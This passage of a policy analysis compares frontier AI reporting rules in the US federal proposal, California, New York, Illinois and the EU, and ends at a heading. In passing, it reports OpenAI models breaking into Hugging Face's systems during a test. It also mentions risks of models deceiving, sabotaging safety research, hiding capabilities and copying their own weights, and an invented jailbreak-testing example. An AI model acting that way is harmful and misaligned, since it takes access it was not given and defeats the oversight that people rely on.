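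The burden on companies looked small. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The bureau did not estimate how long its own staff would need to read the answers.

The legal basis was more contentious. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president collect information to judge whether American industry can support the national defence, so the bureau had to present questions about safety as questions about defence. It reasoned that armed forces would use these models in their equipment, where an unreliable model could get people killed, and that the country had to prepare for enemies using them too. The rule set no standards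 for safety or reliability, although in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the government was using an emergency law without an emergency. Bullock thought this was a reasonable complaint about policy but a weak legal argument. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes well beyond weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. But the bureau had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and this collection would have continued indefinitely.

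The companies raised narrower concerns. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and better security for the information. OpenAI wanted standardised questions relevant to national security and limits on how the bureau could use the answers. Neither opposed compulsory reporting in principle. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough. It recommended extra reports between deadlines and a way for employees and outsiders to report voluntarily. It also called for clear criteria for passing urgent information to other bodies, which would have moved the rule closer to Kolt and colleagues' scheme.

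In October 2024, Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. The next president, Donald Trump, withdrew Biden's 2023 policy in his first batch of executive orders, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The bureau seems never to have finalised the reporting rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists as a proposal. The quarterly reports therefore never began, and nobody learned whether the bureau could have used them well. Because the project depended on a president's order, the next president could abandon it without a vote in Congress.

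### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was the kind of discovery that the rule's supporters had in mind. The researchers were testing unreleased models, so officials could not have made the same discovery by testing products on the market.

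The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

The case for secrecy here is strong. Criminals and foreign governments could use a published attack immediately, while replacing cryptography is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. The decision is also consistent with what Anthropic did a few months earlier, in July, when it published attacks that did not affect any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature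 scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

The December findings expose a problem in Kolt and colleagues' proposal. Under its cybersecurity appendix, evidence that a model can break cryptography would go to participating developers and independent experts as well as to government. It would be unsafe to share the method that widely, though a short warning might be safe.

Secrecy also makes the findings hard to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. In December, outside cryptographers had no code to run. They also couldn't check the companies' assurance that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies withheld the dates.

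The public had to rely on official descriptions, which did not obviously agree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's separate notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be accurate, because the NSA was urging a faster switch for national security systems, some of which hold information that must stay secret for decades. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) notes that attackers can store encrypted material now and hope to read it later.

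The two companies chose to cooperate, and their statement does not mention any legal duty to report. A less scrupulous developer might have kept such a discovery to itself or sold it, so the episode does not show that a duty is unnecessary. But the Commerce rule would not have guaranteed a prompt report, because it did not require companies to notify the bureau as soon as they found something dangerous. IAPS had identified this gap.

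Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but doubts that secrecy can contain a discovery for long. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when people need time to assess and fix a weakness. But she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making it themselves.

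The December case supports her view. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a foreign laboratory with a capable model could find them without stealing anything. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Their announcement also revealed to everyone else that such weaknesses exist. Secrecy can therefore give defenders some time, but this helps only if they use it to replace the vulnerable systems. The companies and the government have publicly urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, and a bank or hospital can follow that advice without knowing how the attacks work.

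## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to publish AI impact reports. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and the other two states followed with laws that copy most of it. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) suspects that the states coordinated their laws.

### "Trust but verify"

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have comprehensive safety protocols in place before training a frontier model, and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, counts the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", among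 the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer state bills it examined contains one.

Newsom then asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. Any such group has to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting too late. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts.

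*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with rules that produce evidence. The state would make developers publish information about their systems and would give other people ways to check it. Independent experts could test the models, employees could report problems without losing their jobs, and officials could collect reports of harm after release. Later laws could then draw on this evidence. The report calls this approach "trust but verify" and does not endorse any particular bill.

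Bommasani and colleagues take a broad view of what counts as evidence. Medicine often relies on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they would also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. They do not want governments to wait for observed harm, because some harm may be irreversible. They also warn that early choices about a technology can shape it for decades, as happened with the internet.

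This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the evidence being reliable and on legislators acting on it. Reliability is doubtful if a company designs the tests, runs them and summarises the results with nobody checking. And a state that collected reports for ten years without changing a rule would pay for the policy without getting its main benefit.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. According to the committee's analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in September 2025 in response to opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and moved the assessments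 of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries. The remaining ways to check a company's claims are incident reports, the confidential summaries and tips from employees.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless it was amended further.

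### What SB 53 makes developers write

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
- choosing precautions on the basis of those tests;
- reviewing the tests and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in its own work;
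- using outsiders to assess the risks and the precautions;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that the company does all this;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

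These items cover most of what an impact report should disclose, including containment. But the committee describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risk, so a developer could apparently satisfy the item on outsiders by writing that it does not use any.

Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a model, including a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller company's report could therefore be a single page that doesn't discuss the model's dangers.

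Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. The report on Northmoor 5 has to summarise only the biological risk tests that Northmoor promises in its framework, whether there are six or one, so weaknesses in the framework carry over into every report. Northmoor can also publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, which leaves the public no time to object before the release.

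Northmoor decides for itself what to redact within the permitted grounds. It could reasonably remove the names of the viruses in its tests to protect public safety, and explain that the names might help an attacker. It could also remove an embarrassing score and call it a trade secret, since no official has to approve redactions before publication. Northmoor must keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could ask for it later.

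The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban seems to cover blog posts and interviews too, because it is not limited to the required documents. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Northmoor would not break the law if it sincerely predicted that its model was safe and was wrong, but it could if it claimed to have run a test that it had skipped.

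### Protection for employees

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

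Other staff have narrower protection. General California law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, according to METR's comparison of the state laws, updated in July 2026. An engineer outside the risk team could safely report a breach of the framework, but might have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower section. This could be a serious gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models by attacking them, because those testers may see the worst results first.

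### What a $1 million fine is worth

California can fine a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation, and that only the attorney general can sue for it.

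A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. The fine can't be a larger share for any large developer, because the law puts only companies above $500 million in this category. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it would be 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The earlier version of the bill was much tougher on the smallest companies it covered, since a $10 million fine on a company with $100 million in revenue would have taken 10% of a year's revenue.

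A company that stood to gain $50 million by releasing a model a week early could treat a single fine as a business expense. The fines could add up if a court counted each missing assessment or broken promise as a separate violation, but no court seems to have decided how to count them. A company might worry more about the investigation, which could expose internal documents and embarrass it in front of customers, but that deterrent works only if someone notices the violation.

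### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS, but goes further than SB 53 in several ways.

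The New York State Legislature's amended text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics. Northmoor might satisfy California by writing that it tests its models for biological risks and applies suitable safeguards, but New York could reasonably expect it to name the tests, the scores that matter and the safeguards each score triggers. Most large developers will probably write one framework for both states, so people in California may also benefit from New York's wording.

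The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact, but no safety information. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that a registration portal opened on 10 November 2026.

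The companies also pay for the office, in proportional shares. The state can therefore hire people without waiting for the legislature to find the money, which partly solves the problem of officials receiving technical reports without the staff to understand them. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day (only $365,000 a year) plus the unpaid share. For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each one after that. The higher figure is 0.6% of $500 million.

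The office's most important power is to make rules. It can adopt the regulations it needs to implement the act, and can consider further reporting or publication duties if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring information after a critical safety incident and requiring companies to send their frameworks to the office. The office could probably define what "in detail" means, which might force companies to state their thresholds precisely. It doesn't seem to have the power to choose the thresholds itself or make a company delay a release.

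### The audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act requires a disclosure statement similar to New York's, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two. They must also have an independent third party audit them every year, which Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires.

California and New York both considered requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator. According to CSIS, California legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. The first version of New York's bill also included the requirement, but it was removed after fierce opposition. Both states now require developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

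The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. As METR describes the process, Northmoor hires an auditor who understands frontier model safety, follows generally accepted auditing standards and has no financial interest in the company. Northmoor pays the auditor, but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. It has to provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, although it can restrict copying, require confidentiality and make the auditor read the materials on its premises.

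The auditor's report states whether Northmoor has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. It describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommends corrections, and assesses the company's internal controls. Northmoor must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, which can ask for access to the full version. Northmoor must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

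The act requires the auditor to check compliance, not to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose Northmoor's framework commits it to asking each new model 100 questions about dangerous viruses and adding safeguards if the model answers more than 80 correctly. Northmoor 5 answers 74 correctly, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor can confirm that Northmoor ran the test, recorded the score accurately and followed its rule. Northmoor would then pass the audit even if Northmoor 5 could help someone make a pandemic virus. It would fail if it had skipped the test, whether or not the model was dangerous.

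Auditors under SB 315 compare a company with its own framework because they need a standard, and Illinois has not written one for safety. Financial audits have a similar limit, since an auditor can confirm that a company's accounts are accurate without saying that it is a good investment. But accountants work from detailed rules that the companies they audit did not write, while each developer writes most of its own rules under SB 315.

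A procedural audit would catch a company that ignored its promises, a serious failure that outsiders can rarely see. It could also show which parts of a framework are too vague to check. Developers might respond by promising less. New York's requirement for detail might limit this, because a company that removed precise commitments to satisfy an Illinois auditor could break New York's law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
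|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes it "in detail" | Similar to California's |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California's |

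### What the states can do with the reports

All three states make developers publish material on their own websites, but much of what officials receive stays confidential. California will publish a yearly anonymised summary of incident reports for the legislature and governor, but not the individual reports. From 2027 its attorney general will produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028. In Illinois the public will also see redacted audits, in which an outsider assesses each company by name.

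New York's office also has more freedom to recommend changes than California's Department of Technology. Its yearly report can propose updates to any part of the act and include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. If several companies had similar near-misses, the office could suggest a new duty. California's department recommends changes only to the definitions of who is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general change those definitions directly, but the legislature now has to pass any update.

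California's one small rulemaking power lets its Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that companies may follow instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds similar provisions in all three laws, which should spare companies from filing different accounts of the same event.

Reports could be much more useful if governments shared them, since a dangerous model can cause harm in more than one state. California's officials can pass on incident and whistleblower reports, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office has wider discretion. It can send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to "other governmental entities", which the act does not limit to New York's own agencies.

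*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, proposes using this power. Financial regulators already have a platform that could serve as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. New York put its AI office inside a financial regulator, so this may be easier there than elsewhere. Narayan is concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public ones. A state with no frontier AI law of its own would otherwise have little way to learn about these models.

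The proposal would cost far less than building fifty separate reporting systems, and developers would not have to write fifty reports. Keeping the reports confidential would be harder, because New York's act exempts the reports the state shares from its own public records law but not from the laws of states such as Ohio or Texas. New York would need to know that a receiving state could keep sensitive material secret before sending it. Each new recipient would also be another target for hackers, a problem that also arises when developers share dangerous findings with one another.

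### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies have published frameworks and transparency reports, but California's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. There is no official public figure yet for how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken the law came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. OpenAI had classified the new model as high risk but, according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

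OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

This dispute shows a basic weakness of SB 53. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and published its interpretation alongside the release. That interpretation may well be what OpenAI had always intended, but a framework does little to restrain a company that can resolve ambiguities in its own favour when it releases a model. An official power to demand clearer wording would help, and New York's office may have one from January 2027.

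In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the February dispute, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The remaining argument would be about exactly what OpenAI had promised.

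ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this pattern of enforcement about six weeks before the law took effect. It objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both accusations came from the Midas Project, a group with no official role, and reached the public through the press. Publication still has some value, since it allowed the group to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had released. The group could not have checked a precaution that left no public trace, such as a limit on which employees may use a model.

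The attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not seem to have announced any fines under SB 53 as of early December 2026. His office is investigating OpenAI over a separate event in July, when the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

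SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considers this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A September 2025 amendment had narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

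### Gaps in the laws

In the Carnegie study of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They say California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

The shortage of evaluation would affect every state's law, because California can't verify a company's claims without people who know how to test frontier models, and Illinois will need the same expertise for its auditors by 2028. The Hugging Face case shows the gap in incident information, since a law meant to produce evidence missed one of the year's most important pieces of evidence. Automated research is difficult because it would happen inside a company, before any release that requires a transparency report. The confidential summaries on internal use might warn officials, but SB 53 gives nobody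 the power to stop the work.

Several of the study's contributors have a stake in this approach. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was a lead writer of the 2025 California report. One of that report's leaders helped write the study and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Their knowledge of the law makes the study's list of gaps more useful, but their stake makes their support for the law's design weaker evidence that the design is right.

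AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also supports the three states' approach. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a strong reason not to write a particular test into a statute, where it might be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason to deny officials any power over standards, because an office can update a regulation much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

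Some legislators already want to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to give New York's regulators more authority over how companies develop models, require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit the computing power that developers use. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators opened their new session in December with bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers.

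Licensing auditors would let the state decide who is competent to audit a frontier developer, instead of leaving that choice entirely to the developer paying for the audit. But a licensed auditor would still need a standard for deciding whether a model is safe, and none of the three states has written one.

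## The European Union's model report

The European Union has no official standard for a safe model either, but developers that follow its Code of Practice must write their own and obey it. They may release a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and they must explain that judgment to a regulator in a Safety and Security Model Report. None of the three American state laws requires as much.

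### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act is binding law, while the Code is a voluntary guide to complying with part of it. Article 55 of the act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The model report comes from the Code, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

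According to METR, these duties apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and offers it in the EU. The duties don't depend on revenue, so a laboratory with rich investors and few sales has the same basic duties as Google, although small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. This makes the law less predictable for companies, but it lets officials deal with a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

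The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the following year as a grace period, when developers could work with the AI Office without facing enforcement. The Office cannot enforce the rules against models already on the market until August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (AI, Data & Analytics Network).

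In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list probably makes support for that chapter look broader than it is, because the chapter matters only to companies whose models carry systemic risk, and several signatories may never train a model large enough to carry it. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and METR reports that Meta declined to sign.

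Meta still has to obey the act. Under Article 55, a developer that has not signed the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could use its own methods and format, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they were good enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs that assessment, so officials may still compare a non-signatory's work with the Code. Even for a company that signs, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code itself.

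### What goes into the report

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues contains ten commitments. The first is to write a framework much like the one California requires, and the seventh is to write a model report.

The report starts with the model's design, abilities and training, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company has to say how people have used the model and will probably use it, including any use in building or testing other models. The report also describes the model's different versions, because some may have weaker safeguards. Finally, it sets out how the model should behave: which principles it should follow, which instructions take priority in a conflict, which topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

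Next the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which none of the American state laws seems to require.

That conclusion rests on an assessment of at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
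- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include threats to mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. For each risk they identify, they work out how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity, in words or numbers.

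The AI Office gets much more of the evidence than readers of a transparency report. The company must provide all relevant test results, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human performance where it can. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick only the answers that make the model look safe.

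Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. They must have relevant expertise and be financially independent of the company, which must give them enough access, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. The model report includes any reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why the company chose them.

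The company then describes its safeguards and their limitations. For security, it has to name the kinds of attacker it is defending against. These must include insiders and criminal groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Under the Code, the model itself can count as an insider if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

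The company also outlines for officials how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future models may differ. It must report anything that materially changes the risks, such as a much more efficient training method or signs that people can no longer follow the model's written reasoning.

A signatory must update a model's report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip a six-month update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

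### An invented example: cyberattacks

Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary developer, wants to sell Northmoor 5 in Europe. All the numbers here are invented. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows in more detail how a hypothetical developer might apply the Code.

Northmoor measures the risk by how many of 100 simulated company networks a model can break into without human help. Its framework sets three tiers in advance:

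- below 20 networks, Northmoor's usual safeguards are enough;
- from 20 to 59, it must block requests for help with attacks, and fewer than 5% of determined attempts may get past the block;
- at 60 or more, it will not release the model.

The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there is always a further result that would change the company's plans.

Northmoor's own testers get the model into 41 networks. An outside evaluator with better software tools gets it into 46, and Northmoor uses the higher figure. Tests can miss some of what a model can do, and attackers may build better tools after the release, so Northmoor adds a safety margin of 10 networks. The total of 56 puts the model near the top of the middle tier.

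The safeguards do worse. Testers make 1,000 attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack, and 30 succeed, a failure rate of 3%. Northmoor doubles the rate to 6% to allow for tricks that nobody has invented yet. That is over the limit, so Northmoor can't release the model. It adds a second filter to check the model's answers and repeats the assessment. 12 attempts succeed, or 1.2%, which doubles to 2.4%. Northmoor decides that the risk is acceptable. It reaches the same conclusion about the other risks and the overall risk, and releases the model on 1 June.

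The model report should describe both rounds, because the failed one helps explain the risk. The section on the reasons for proceeding justifies the tiers and the margins. It also names two developments that would undermine the decision to proceed. One is a set of tools that gets the model into 50 networks, since the margin would then put the model in the top tier. The other is a trick that gets past the filters at least 2.5% of the time.

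In October, Northmoor wants to give the model a tool for scanning networks, which raises the score to 52. Northmoor has to finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. With the margin, the score is 62, so Northmoor's own framework forbids the release. If someone outside the company published a way to defeat the filters, Northmoor would have to bring the risk back down, but it would have "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

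### Who decides what is acceptable

Northmoor chose every number in this example. If it had not doubled the failure rate, the model would have passed the first time, and a less cautious company might have set the limit at 10%. The Code restricts these choices. It requires testing methods that are at least state of the art, and a margin that is appropriate to the risk and allows for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and possible safeguard failures. The AI Office can challenge a carelessly chosen tier, whereas an auditor in Illinois only checks whether the company followed its own framework.

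But people can disagree about what words like "appropriate" require, and officials need a way to compare companies' choices. GovAI argues that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the Office. Methods, human baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes scores hard to compare. GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the standard public release and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, in which selected customers get capabilities that ordinary users don't. If Northmoor gave security firms a version without its filters, officials could not use the 1.2% failure rate to judge the risk from that version.

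Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. A safety claim depends on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. This is not entirely true of companies that signed the Code, because they must describe how they decided to proceed and keep track of their key risk decisions so they can show them to the Office on request. The objection is more convincing when applied to the public, who may never see these choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

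A common set of tests would make comparison easier still. But developers might train their models to do well on those tests, or the tests might soon become too easy. The Office could avoid some of these problems by standardising only how developers report their results, including the tools the testers used and the human scores for comparison.

### Who sees the report

The AI Office receives the full report. A company may redact it only if national security law requires it to, and the Office must protect confidential information. This arrangement resembles the responsible-reporting proposal from Kolt and colleagues. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that proposal, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

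The company must deliver the report by the time the model goes on the market. It does not need officials' approval to release the model, and the Code does not guarantee them any time to read the report first. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after the release. In that case, the company must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks. Officials could receive the detailed test results three weeks after customers get the model.

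The public gets less, because signatories publish summaries of their framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a model report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish anything about a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

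The case for keeping the full report confidential is much the same as in that proposal. If Northmoor had to publish everything, attackers would learn how people got past its filters, and competitors would learn its plans for the next six months. Northmoor would also have a reason to write less, so officials would know less too.

These are good reasons to publish a summary instead of the full report, but they do not justify sometimes publishing nothing. The company first judges whether a summary is necessary, and its reasons for deciding against one may also stay private. The test is also hard to apply in advance. An outside researcher might notice a flaw in Northmoor's cyberattack tests, but nobody can know that publication would help until the researcher has read the summary. A simpler rule would require a short summary of every report and let the company remove dangerous details.

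Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories have published summaries, and the Code does not create a public register of them. Outsiders would find it difficult to count them, because a company's system card might serve as its summary and publishing no summary might be legal.

The weakness may matter less for the largest American developers, because state laws already require them to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. It matters more for a company whose largest model used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Such a company is subject to the European rules but not the American ones, so it might never have to publish an account of its model's risks.

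The Code does give the public another source of information: independent evaluators, who could reveal problems that a company left out of its own summary. After a release, signatories must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than an earlier one. The evaluators can publish what they find, and the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety.

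### The AI Office's powers

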